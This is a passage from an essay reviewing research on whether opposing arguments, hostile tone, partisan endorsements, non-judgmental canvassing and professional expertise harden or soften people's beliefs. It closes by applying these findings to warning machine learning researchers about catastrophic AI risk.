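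Distrust of the speaker works in a similar way. If a listener thinks an organisation would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, perhaps because warnings bring in donations, then the warning is no evidence of danger and the listener should ignore it. If the listener thinks the organisation warns people mostly when it has nothing better to report, the warning is a reason to worry less. Outsiders may think the listener is wrong about the organisation, but the reaction makes sense given what the listener believes.

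Coppock gives a numerical version of the first case. A climate sceptic puts the chance that climate change is real at 1%. The sceptic thinks scientists would be 99% likely to report warming if it were happening and 98% likely if it were not. After reading such a report, the sceptic's estimate rises to 1.01%, which is a change in the right direction but too small to measure.

Reasoning of this kind can also produce the one-sided ratings that Lord and colleagues found. Coppock's sceptics start out thinking that 5% of studies are good. They believe that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real and that a poor one has a 95% chance. They should therefore put the chance that a study is good at about 0.05% if it finds that climate change is real and 51% if it finds the opposite. They would also have good reason to spend longer looking for faults in the first kind of study.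 Their beliefs about climate change are wrong, but the ratings don't show that they reason in order to protect those beliefs.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because with suitable assumptions Bayes' rule (the rule of probability behind these calculations) can fit a change in belief of any size in either direction. Coppock therefore claims only that if people reason by Bayes' rule, they must have fairly similar ideas about what counts as evidence. He does not claim that parallel updating shows they reason this way.

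Varying the quality of the argument can distinguish reasonable hardening from the defensive kind. A listener who reasons like the researcher above will move away from the speaker's position after a weak case and towards it after a strong one. If defensiveness is the cause, a strong case should provoke at least as much resistance as a weak one, because it threatens the belief more.

### People who do not have to listen

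The rival account also has a problem, because "ordinary reasons" can explain any failure afterwards. Its advocates can always say that the argument was weak, that the audience distrusted the speaker or that people forgot the message. Evidence supports the account only where it makes a prediction that could fail. It predicts that opponents who receive good information will, on average, end up closer to the position that information supports than opponents who don't, and most of the experiments confirm this.

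But in nearly all of those experiments the researchers decided who received the information. Participants in online surveys had agreed to take part, usually for money, and the researchers showed an article to those assigned to read it. Coppock's claims are therefore about people who have been exposed to a message. He accepts that people prefer information they already agree with, but his experiments are designed to keep that preference from affecting who sees the message. In ordinary life, a reader who disliked Paul's first paragraph could stop reading.

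The effect of a talk on a whole profession is roughly the share of people who listen multiplied by the average effect on listeners. If 1,000 researchers are invited, 40 come, and the talk moves them by 0.1 SD, average opinion among the thousand moves by 0.004 SD. The 40 are also unlikely to be typical. Parallel updating suggests that the other 960 might have moved by a similar amount if they had attended, but the organiser cannot make them attend.

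The conversations about conspiracy theories have the same limitation. The participants had signed up for a study, were willing to describe their beliefs, and stayed for all three rounds. A committed believer can be persuaded under these conditions, but we cannot infer from this how many would start such a conversation at home or continue after the first unwelcome reply.

A talk might also shift its listeners' views slightly towards the speaker's while annoying a quarter of them so much that they never attend another. To measure that loss, an experimenter would have to invite everyone, including a comparison group, to a second talk and see who came.

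## Whether a hostile tone or an opposing messenger causes hardening

Most of the experiments that support the rival account used calm articles and videos on subjects the researchers had picked. Opinions might still harden when a message attacks something a person cares about deeply, or when the audience resents its tone or source. If an attack on a deeply held belief is enough, the content of the argument causes the hardening and a kinder tone won't help. If hardening requires an insult or an unwelcome messenger, a speaker can often avoid it by changing the tone or having someone else deliver the message.

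### Arguments against people's strongest opinions

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) tested both possibilities in five experiments. They asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position in a sentence. GPT-3, an earlier language model than the one in the conspiracy experiments, condensed each sentence into a statement, such as "I believe that Congress should address the issue of healthcare costs." Participants rated their agreement with their own statement from 1 to 7, and the model wrote arguments for or against it.

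This method did find strong opinions. In the second experiment, average agreement was 6.76 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for an issue that participants followed but did not feel strongly about. About three quarters of participants had held their position for more than four years.

The first experiment, in autumn 2022, had 1,782 usable participants. They read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about every argument. Half were told to be fair. The others were told not to worry about accuracy and to consider what each statement meant to them given their beliefs, which should have made hardening more likely. People disparaged about 25% of the opposing arguments and 9% of the supporting ones. Yet their agreement with their own position was almost the same whichever arguments they had read, differing by at most 0.03 points.

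Participants may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, so in the second experiment Velez and Liu waited a week between the first questions and the arguments. Of the 1,137 people with a usable statement, those who were told to be fair and read opposing or mixed arguments ended up nearly 0.2 points less certain, on a nine-point scale, than those who read only supporting ones. Again, people did not harden on average. In both experiments they argued back, as expected under the backfire account, but did not become more certain of their position.

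The third experiment used longer arguments and a better comparison group. In December 2022, Velez and Liu randomly gave 2,000 people either an unrelated news-like text or a passionate but civil paragraph by someone who "strongly disagrees" with their position. The paragraph lowered participants' agreement with their own position by 0.51 points (0.26 SD), more than twice the effect Coppock considers typical. Their certainty didn't change. People who knew more about politics moved further towards the opposing argument, although Taber and Lodge's theory predicts that they would resist it most.

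Answers varied more in this third experiment than in the second (an SD of about 2 points, compared with 0.8), so these participants were probably less committed or less careful. But Velez and Liu had screened out unintelligible answers, and the effect was similar among attentive and inattentive people.

### Hostile arguments

Most participants had reached the top of the agreement scale, so Velez and Liu tested four new measures on 338 people and kept two. "Attitude defence" measures how willing people are to defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech. "Attitude extremity" measures what sacrifices they would make for it. Later, only 13% of participants reached the top of the defence scale and fewer than 1% reached the top of the extremity scale.

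In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people in October 2023, the researchers told the model to write an "emotionally charged" paragraph that "directly attacks what the person said". Someone who wanted free public universities, for example, read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. The model used no derogatory terms, so these paragraphs were milder than much of what people write online. In the fifth experiment, with 1,922 people later that month, the researchers randomly assigned each person to read a hostile paragraph, a civil one or an unrelated text.

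The table shows the effect of each argument compared with the unrelated text, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean hardening.

| Experiment and argument | Attitude defence | Attitude extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, hostile | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.18 (0.06) |
| Fifth, hostile | −0.02 (0.09) | +0.20 (0.07) |
| Fifth, civil | −0.22 (0.09) | +0.09 (0.07) |

Hostile arguments made people more extreme in both experiments, but made them more ready to defend their position only in the fourth. The increase in extremity in the fourth experiment was about half the gap between people who knew little about politics and people who knew a lot.

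Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments were uniquely polarizing. The fifth experiment is the best test because it varied the tone and kept the measures the same, but it only partly supports their conclusion. On extremity, the hostile paragraph hardened people 0.11 points more than the civil one. If the groups were about the same size, that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. On defence, the gap was 0.20 points, more than twice its standard error, but it arose because the civil paragraph softened people while the hostile one left them where they were. Hostility therefore seems to make a speaker less persuasive, but whether it does so enough to harden opinion depends on the measure.

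Both new measures also assess what people would do for their position, not how sure they are that it is right. After an insult, a student might be more willing to give a speech supporting free tuition without becoming more convinced that the policy would work.

These results count against the version of the backfire account in which an opposing argument alone hardens a belief. Civil arguments against people's most important opinions left those opinions unchanged or softened them, apart from the small and uncertain rise in extremity in the fifth experiment. Taber and Lodge can fairly reply that they always expected hardening to require heated arguments. But if the heat causes the hardening, their account becomes hard to distinguish from reactance.

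### Endorsements that put people off

An endorsement contains no argument, so it shows the effect of the messenger's name more directly than a hostile paragraph, which combines an argument with an insult.

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and two colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Coppock's book makes the case for parallel updating. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers asked 14,946 people whether they would get a free vaccine that was safe, effective and approved through a fast-track process. For some people, the description also named someone who endorsed the vaccine.

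About two thirds of people who read no endorsement said they were likely to get the vaccine. Donald Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points (standard error 2.6). Democrats and independents who leaned Democratic became less willing, while strong Republicans became more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points (standard error 2.4), with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the average drop and the partisan split disappeared.

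By April 2021, Joe Biden was president and many Americans had been vaccinated, so the researchers surveyed 7,249 who had not. Biden's endorsement lowered their willingness to be vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's lowered it by 10.9, each with a standard error of about 3.5. Willingness fell among Democrats as well as Republicans. The average effect of Fauci's endorsement was now negative, though not distinguishable from zero. His reputation may have fallen, but the sample had also changed because it left out people who were already vaccinated.

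These losses count as hardening, but the people who backed away would otherwise have said they were likely to get vaccinated. They gave up a favourable view because of who shared it, which is different from defending an old belief against attack.

The same researchers found no such reversal when they gave people facts or official guidance. In June 2021, mentioning that a mask policy followed the recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised support for it by 6 points, and in September the same mention raised support for a stricter policy by 1.5 points. In autumn 2022, information about a likely winter surge and the value of boosters raised vaccinated adults' willingness to get a booster by 8.3 points and parents' willingness to get one for their vaccinated children by 16.2 points. The effects did not differ detectably between the parties.

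This comparison favours information partly because the audiences differed. The largest gains came from people who had already accepted a vaccine. When Baxter-King and colleagues gave unvaccinated adults more detail about the virus in 2021, the effects were −1.0 and +1.6 points, both indistinguishable from zero. So information did not persuade that audience either, but it didn't put them off as Biden and Obama had. The researchers also did not preregister their analyses, because their public health partners needed quick answers.

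They describe two explanations for the effects of endorsements. In the identity model, people bring their views into line with their group's, as identity-protective cognition implies. In the inference model, people treat the endorser as a clue to what the endorsed thing is like. For example, a Democrat who distrusted Trump could reasonably have suspected that a fast-track vaccine he praised weeks before an election had been rushed for political reasons. Both models can explain the reaction to Trump, but the identity model has more trouble explaining Democrats who backed away after endorsements from Biden and Obama. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to their party, or they may have taken any endorsement as a bad sign.

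Reactance is another possible explanation. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* describes an experiment in Kazakhstan in which endorsements of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from three authorities, including the country's Chief Sanitary Doctor, all backfired among parents. The researchers argue that parents resisted the idea of any authority guiding their decision, after a pandemic in which many had felt coerced. When they included people without children, they found no effect. That fits reactance theory, since only parents had a decision to protect, but parents could also have distrusted all three authorities for the same reason.

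Endorsements do not always put people off. *Assessing WHO's influence* reports an experiment in autumn 2020 in which the World Health Organization's endorsement made people in Canada, Japan and the United States willing to get a vaccine sooner. Endorsements from the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation had similar effects. By contrast, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found little evidence that reading about the scientific journal's endorsement of Biden for president changed people's views of his or Trump's competence.

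A messenger's party also affects trust in the messenger more than it affects opinions on the issue. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on plans to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger more than a Democratic one by 1.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but supported the plans only 0.37 points more when the messenger was Republican. Among Democrats, the corresponding gaps in favor of a Democratic messenger were 1.26 and 0.41.

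### Arguments that one's own leader rejects

If people protect their place in a group, an argument should persuade them much less once they learn that the group's leader rejects it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. They told some Democrats that Biden opposed the position in the message, and some Republicans that Trump opposed it.

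Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that party leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the messages did. But the messages had about as much effect on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on people who didn't. Suppose 50% of a party's supporters favour a policy, their leader's opposition lowers that to 40%, and an argument for the policy raises support by 4 points. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, support would stay at 40%, but the findings suggest it would rise to about 44%. A campaigner who saw support fall from 50% to 44% might conclude that the argument had backfired, when it had recovered some of the support lost to the leader's opposition.

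Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under several further checks. However, the experiment presented the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually add. It also tested opposition from a friendly leader rather than an argument delivered by an opponent.

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, come closer to testing an opposing speaker. Participants heard speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, or the same words from an actor. The leader's own voice changed beliefs beyond the effect of the words only when members of his party heard him say something unexpected. This result gives no sign that hearing an opponent hardens people when the opponent also gives reasons. In the vaccine experiments,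 by contrast, the endorser's name was the only new information people had.

Knowing more about a policy also seems to reduce the influence of party. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two experiments in which factual details about policies weakened the effect of a party's position, but prompting people to think harder did not. This favours the inference model, since people need a party's opinion less as a clue once they know what a policy does. Details should matter less to someone who follows the party to keep friends. People do not follow their leaders to every position, either. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports that Republicans who considered an issue important were less willing to follow Trump to a liberal position on it and more willing to follow him to a conservative one.

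A welcome messenger might persuade people whom others cannot. In October 2021 researchers spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's favourable remarks about the Covid-19 vaccine. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that it led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county where the advertisement ran, or about 104,000 in total. The estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about one time in ten (one-tailed *p* = 0.097).

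### Conversations without judgement

If hostility makes persuasion harder, a non-judgmental approach might make it easier. Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives" in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. A canvasser asks for a voter's opinion, listens without criticising it, and trades stories with the voter before making any argument. In their first experiment, on unauthorized immigrants, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and talked about immigrants they knew.

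Researchers recruited voters through what looked like an unrelated survey and assigned them at random to one of three visits. One group got the full conversation, a second heard the same arguments without the stories and the listening, and a third had a brief chat about another subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people in Tennessee and California in autumn 2018, while Trump was campaigning against illegal immigration.

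The full conversation made attitudes towards immigrants 0.08 SD more favourable, and the effect lasted for an average of four and a half months. This estimate includes people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the effect was about 0.12 SD. The share of pro-immigrant policies that the average voter strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

Arguments alone moved attitudes by 0.02 SD, which is not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out an average hardening of more than about 0.02 SD, even though strangers had arrived uninvited to argue about one of the most divisive subjects in the country. This is strong evidence against backfire outside the laboratory, but the effect was also smaller than the rival account would lead a campaigner to hope for.

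Two more experiments concerned transgender people. In one, with 1,858 people, canvassers either exchanged stories and showed a video of a transgender woman's experience, or relied on the video for the story. Both versions had an effect of 0.08 SD, which lasted at least a month and persisted despite an opposing advertisement. In the other, with 2,637 people, canvassers telephoned voters instead of visiting them, and the effect was 0.04 SD. Both effects were smaller than the 0.16 SD the same researchers had reported in 2016 from conversations with 501 people in Florida.

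The gap between the full conversation and the arguments alone was only 0.06 SD, and the full conversation lasted 11 minutes instead of 5. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains the gap, because longer conversations were no more effective than shorter ones in the second experiment. However, they never separated listening from storytelling, so the stories may account for most of the effect. They later ran experiments to separate three kinds of storytelling, and in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) they credit "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

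The success of these conversations doesn't favour any one account. Kalla and Broockman explain it partly by autonomy, since people see stories as less manipulative than arguments, and partly by self-image, since a listener who doesn't judge makes it easier to admit a mistake. The first explanation comes from reactance theory and the second resembles identity protection. The rival account could also explain the success, since a stranger's story can tell a voter something new.

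### Separating pressure from insult

The hostile paragraphs have the same ambiguity. In the one about free universities, the accusation that the reader wants handouts is an insult, and the instruction to take responsibility is pressure. Reactance theory predicts that the pressure will cause hardening, while identity-protective cognition predicts that the insult will, because it threatens the reader's standing. Velez and Liu suggest a simpler process, in which people answer aggression with aggression, but they did not measure any of these processes in the two experiments with hostile arguments.

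It would be better to vary pressure and insult independently. One message could insult readers but leave the decision to them, and another could praise their intelligence but tell them they must change their minds. Measuring anger would not settle the question, and neither would asking readers separately about pressure and insult, because an annoyed reader may report both.

People could also take hostility as a sign that the speaker lacks good evidence. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

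| Version of the message | Reactance | Identity protection | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure without insult | Hardening | Little effect | Little effect |
| Insult without pressure | Little effect | Hardening | Hardening, if the insult suggests a weak case |
| Insult, with friends seeing the reader's answers | No extra hardening | More hardening | No extra hardening |
| Insult with strong evidence | Hardening remains if there is also pressure | Hardening remains | Softening |

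Such an experiment would need a comparison group that reads no message, and it would need to measure both belief and willingness to act. About 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. With five groups (the first two versions, a civil message, a message with both pressure and insult, and the comparison group), the experiment would need about 7,850 people.

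## Whether expertise protects people from identity-protective reasoning

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Experts could respond differently, but researchers disagree about how. Skill with evidence may help people find fault with findings that threaten their side. The original numeracy experiment suggested this, but most later attempts did not reproduce the result. Alternatively, training may teach people to focus on what matters for a question and ignore whom the answer helps.

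The law is a good place to test whether expertise protects people from identity-protective reasoning, because lawyers share rules about which facts matter and because people's values affect how they see legal disputes. *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post by Kahan, describes an experiment in which 200 Americans watched a video of a protest and decided, as jurors, whether the protesters had intimidated passers-by. Half believed they were watching a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the others believed they were watching students protest against the US military's exclusion of openly gay people. People with opposed values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked or threatened anyone, as did people with the same values who believed they were watching different protests.

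### Two cases with the parties swapped

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave a similar test to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. (The paper's sample description gives 225 lawyers and 250 students, but only the figures above add up to its total of 1,554.) Everyone imagined being a judge and ruled on two cases. Each case depended on an ambiguous law and came in two versions, and each person saw only one version of each.

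In the first case, a law forbade people to leave "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife reserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally, and in the other they were construction workers who wanted the water to drink while they built a fence to keep such people out.

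In the second case, a law made it a crime for an official to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information. A police officer knew that his information was confidential but not that the law forbade him to disclose it. In one version, he told a family-planning centre, which gave information on birth control and abortion, that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he told a religious centre counselling women on alternatives to abortion that an applicant belonged to a group supporting abortion rights.

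The meaning of "debris" or "knowingly" does not depend on who benefits, so if people with opposed values changed their rulings in opposite directions when the parties changed, their values must have influenced how they read the law. The table shows the percentage of people who found that the water containers broke the law.

| Group and values | Aid workers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualist | 77 | 41 |
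| Public, egalitarian communitarian | 52 | 74 |
| Students, hierarchical individualist | 63 | 36 |
| Students, egalitarian communitarian | 43 | 32 |
| Lawyers, hierarchical individualist | 40 | 33 |
| Lawyers, egalitarian communitarian | 33 | 25 |

Among the public, hierarchical individualists were 36 percentage points more likely to rule against the aid workers than against the construction workers, and egalitarian communitarians were 22 points less likely. The study's statistical model estimates the effect of values at 29 points, half the difference between these shifts. Lawyers with either set of values were 7 or 8 points more likely to rule against the aid workers. Because both groups of lawyers shifted in the same direction by about the same amount, the estimated effect of their values is −1 point. The estimate for students is 8 points.

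The effects among the public were smaller in the second case. The next table shows the average effect of values estimated by the model across both cases, in percentage points. A negative number means that people leaned slightly against their own side.

| Group | Effect of values | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

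Most judges and most lawyers ruled that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read. The public split almost evenly on whether the officer had broken the law.

The same people also rated the danger of things such as global warming and legal marijuana, and on these the judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else. To avoid putting judges off, Kahan and colleagues measured values with only four statements. A scale that crude might have missed a link between judges' values and their rulings, but it did predict what judges thought about climate change.

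### Professional judgment

Kahan and colleagues set out four possibilities. Judges might be as biased as anyone, or legal training might protect people from bias on every subject. It might protect them only when they reason about law. Or the protection might come from the habit of neutrality judges acquire on the bench, in which case lawyers would not share it. The results fit the third possibility best, though the gap between judges and lawyers (8 points, with a margin of error of 19) is too uncertain to rule out some extra protection from being a judge.

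They attribute the protection to professional judgment, meaning trained habits of attention that direct experts to the features of a problem their field treats as relevant. The idea comes from Howard Margolis, who studied how experts assess risk, and it works roughly like this:

1. During training and practice, an expert meets many cases and learns how they turned out.
2. These cases become a stock of patterns in memory, which the expert corrects by going back over successes and mistakes.
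3. A new case brings a similar pattern to mind before any deliberate reasoning starts.
4. The pattern tells the expert which facts deserve analysis, and the rest get little attention.

A doctor who has no idea what a patient's symptoms might indicate will not order the right test, however well the doctor could interpret the result. Strong chess players do better mainly because they recognise promising positions, not because they calculate more moves ahead. Karl Llewellyn, a legal scholar, called the same ability in lawyers "situation sense", and thought it explained why they agree so often about laws whose wording allows several answers. On this view, a lawyer who reads about the water containers sees a familiar kind of problem about the scope of a prohibition and treats the border as background, while someone without legal training notices the border first.

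Because the patterns experts learn are specific to their field, expertise should protect them only within it. Legal training doesn't teach judges to assess evidence about the climate, so their values influence their conclusions about it as much as other people's values influence theirs.

The idea that professional training protects experts differs from the idea that experts are better reasoners in general. In earlier research, state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of willingness to think past a tempting wrong answer, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If reasoning skill helped people defend their side's views, judges would be among the most biased people in the experiment. Kahan and colleagues therefore wrote that it would be shocking to find judges immune to identity-protective reasoning on every subject, and predicted that training would protect judges and lawyers only when they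 reasoned about law. The judges' even-handedness is less surprising now that most attempts to reproduce the finding that more numerate people are more biased have failed.

### How firm the result is

The evidence that expertise protects against identity-protective reasoning is stronger for judges than for lawyers. The margin of error for judges excludes a bias of more than about 7 points, while the margin for lawyers extends to 16 points, the smallest bias consistent with the public's results. Kahan and colleagues also calculated how well the data fitted different sizes of bias. The judges' answers were 20 times more likely if judges had no bias than if they had a 10-point bias, and about three times more likely than with a 5-point bias. The lawyers' answers were only twice as likely with no bias as with a 10-point bias, and no more likely than with a 5-point bias.

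The result for the students is the most uncertain. Their 12 points cannot be distinguished from zero or from the public's 22, and a bias of about 10 points fits the data best. Kahan and colleagues take this as a sign that professional judgment begins to form in law school. That is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone through training. People who become judges may have been more even-handed from the start, and less even-handed people may have chosen other careers or failed to win appointment. The judges were also volunteers, recruited mostly at judicial conferences, who knew that the research was about legal reasoning. A judge who noticed the politics in the cases would have had good reason to be careful.

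It is also hard to define what counts as unbiased. The researchers, who included three law professors and a serving judge, decided that the parties' identities were legally irrelevant. They were surely right that identity doesn't affect the meaning of "debris". But the experiment showed that judges followed their profession's idea of relevance, and it could not test whether that idea is sound. If a field's training taught its members to ignore something important, professional judgment would lead them all to ignore it, without any defensiveness.

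Older experiments suggest that the protection weakens when the legal question itself involves values. Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci gave judges and law students studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' own opinions did not predict whether they would admit the studies as evidence, a technical question, but did predict whether they gave the studies decisive weight in ruling on whether the death penalty is constitutional. The students' opinions predicted both. Kahan and colleagues reply that constitutional questions properly require moral judgments, so judges who disagree about them are not necessarily biased. That is a fair defence of the judges, but it narrows the claim that expertise protects people, since professional judgment then produces agreement only where the profession has largely settled what matters.

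Sympathy may also sway judges. In a 2015 series of experiments, Andrew Wistrich and colleagues found that judges accepted a claim of medical need for marijuana more often from a married accountant than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation. The judges' politics made no difference. Kahan and colleagues argue that sympathy may not explain the gap, because the law required a serious or debilitating condition, and the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer while the younger man had occasional mild seizures.

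### Scientists who see a finding fail

Kahan and colleagues think their results for judges are a reason to discount, but not dismiss, the suggestion by some commentators that climate scientists' values distort their findings. They add that the best evidence would come from testing the scientists themselves.

There is some evidence that scientists judge research in a one-sided way. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) cites experiments in which scientists rated studies as better when the results supported their own views, and were more critical of manuscripts with unwelcome findings. But these were ratings of quality, and the death-penalty experiments showed that people's beliefs can move with the evidence even when their ratings are one-sided.

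McDiarmid therefore measured beliefs. Psychologists, from graduate students upwards, first read summaries of three published findings each, from a pool of 35 that large teams of laboratories were about to retest. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was real, defined as larger than 0.1 SD. A year to a year and a half later, they read the results of the new tests and gave their estimates again. The dissertation's analysis covers 1,096 people.

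To judge whether they moved far enough, McDiarmid calculated what each person should believe after combining their own first estimate with the new result, giving each a weight according to its precision. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25 SD, with an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. If those beliefs follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is 0.145. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The weights are one divided by the square of each spread, so the combined estimate is

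(47.6 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) ÷ (47.6 + 400) = 0.07 SD

The replication counts for about eight times as much as the earlier belief. The chance that the effect is larger than 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

The table shows the average probability that psychologists gave to an effect being real, and the probability that this calculation recommends.

| New evidence | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
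| Should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved in the right direction in both cases, but not far enough. They went about 60% of the way to the recommended figure when the evidence was against a finding and about 40% of the way when it was in favour. If they had been protecting established findings, they would have moved less in response to unfavourable evidence than to favourable evidence. Regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern, since the estimates that rose had started higher than those that fell.

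McDiarmid looked for defensiveness in several other ways and found little. Psychologists did not become noticeably more critical of a replication's methods after learning that it contradicted them. Those who had hoped a finding would hold up lowered their confidence in it more than others did, apparently in part because they had started out more confident. Among people who began equally confident, each additional point of personal investment on a five-point scale went with a final estimate about 2 points higher, which suggests only slight attachment. People who rated themselves as experts on confirmation bias updated no better than anyone else, although people who scored higher on a measure of intellectual humility updated slightly more.

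Some of the shortfall may be justified, because the recommended figures assume that people trust the replication completely. A psychologist could reasonably suspect that a study carried out elsewhere, years later, did not test quite the same thing. But such doubts cannot explain all of it. Among people who rated the replication as high quality and very similar to the original, confidence in the weakened findings still ended at 17%, compared with a recommended 4%. By contrast, when 214 scientists who were helping to run replications learned the results, they changed their beliefs by more than the evidence justified. They lost most of their confidence in a hypothesis after a statistically nonsignificant result, almost regardless of how large the effect was.

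Of the 1,820 people who took part in the first phase, 482 did not accept the invitation to the second, and they may have been less open to new evidence. The researcher also picked the findings, so most participants had little at stake in the answer. A psychologist can stop believing someone else's finding without losing income or standing.

### Officials and politicians

Officials who work on public policy seem to be less well protected. In *Biased policy professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, whose job is to base policy on evidence. According to a World Bank brief, the sample included 4,724 of the bank's staff and 1,148 from the British department. The researchers adapted the numeracy task to development work. Some participants read a table about a skin cream, and others read the same numbers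 as data on minimum-wage laws and poverty.

Banuri and colleagues found that officials showed confirmation bias in line with their ideology, so their political views affected how well they read the data. The officials also made different choices when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses rather than gains. In a further experiment, officials discussed the problems together, and the researchers concluded that deliberation may reduce some of these biases.

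In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted data on public and private providers of the same service. The politicians' attitudes to private provision biased how they read the data. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias, but it increased the influence of the politicians' existing attitudes.

This seems to contradict the results for judges, because reading such data is part of an official's or politician's work. One possible reason for the difference is that officials and politicians have no shared training that settles which features of a policy problem matter. Officials come from several disciplines and politicians from any, and voters choose politicians partly for their loyalties.

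The tasks were different as well. Views on immigration have no bearing on whether a water container counts as debris, so a judge has no honest reason to let them affect the ruling. But an economist who has read twenty studies of minimum wages has an honest reason to recheck a table that contradicts them, as Anna did with the gun table. The experiments with officials and politicians therefore cannot separate loyalty from prior belief as cleanly as the legal cases do. They still show that working with evidence for a living does not by itself make people evaluate it impartially.

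Most of these experiments also measured performance on a task, not a change in belief. Judges made rulings, and officials and politicians read data. Nobody tried to persuade them, so the results don't show whether persuasion would have hardened their views. The politicians who misread more when they had more evidence may still have shifted their opinions on private provision slightly towards that evidence or away from it. Only the psychologists stated a belief, received evidence about it and stated it again, and their beliefs moved with the evidence.

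### When the finding criticises one's own group

All of these experiments involved political loyalties or mild attachments. Research on video game players comes closer to testing a direct threat, because the evidence reflects badly on what the group does. Peter Nauroth and colleagues studied how people who identify as "gamers" respond to studies reporting that violent games make players more aggressive.

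People who identified strongly as gamers were more likely than others to post online comments discrediting research that threatened gamers' image. Their comments focused on the research methods. Identification did not predict this kind of criticism when the research didn't threaten gamers' image.

A critic could raise the objection about prior beliefs again: strongly identified gamers have played more without noticing themselves becoming violent, so they have better grounds for doubt. Their criticisms may also have been correct, since researchers dispute these studies too. But the third experiment that Nauroth and colleagues published in 2015 partly answers this objection. Before responding to the research, some participants affirmed the value of their group and others affirmed their own value as individuals. After affirming the group, strongly identified gamers were no longer more likely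 to discredit the findings. Affirming the group gave them no new information about games or aggression, so a change in beliefs probably doesn't explain the result. Tappin and colleagues have called for experiments of roughly this kind, which vary the motive without changing beliefs.

Affirming the group helped in this experiment, which also bears on self-affirmation as a remedy. A critic who first acknowledges what a group does well might therefore meet less hostility than one who compliments its members individually, though posting comments is a different outcome from changing one's mind.

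Gamers are not trained to evaluate research on aggression, and most of them don't earn a living from games. The professionals in the other experiments were trained for their tasks, but none of them were told that their own life's work is dangerous. Experts who were told this would be using their professional judgment to assess a threat to their professional identity. The judges' training kept loyalties from outside the law out of their rulings, but the judges did not have to rule on whether the law itself does harm.

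## What each explanation predicts for machine learning researchers

A speaker who warns machine learning researchers about catastrophic AI is asking them whether their field does harm, and their answer affects what they think of their careers. The three explanations of failed outreach differ on which researchers will resist most and why.

### What researchers stand to lose

The most personal stake for researchers is the moral worth of their past work. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In 2023 he told TIME that concluding this work might be catastrophic was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

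Researchers also value the freedom to choose their topics and publish what they build. Bengio told TIME that he stayed out of industry, despite its better salaries and computers, because he wants to be "free in what I do". Warnings about AI often come with proposals to limit this freedom. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, argues that not everyone should be able to develop superhuman AI, and compares such AI to nuclear technology. A researcher who expects such a proposal may feel threatened before the speaker has asked for anything.

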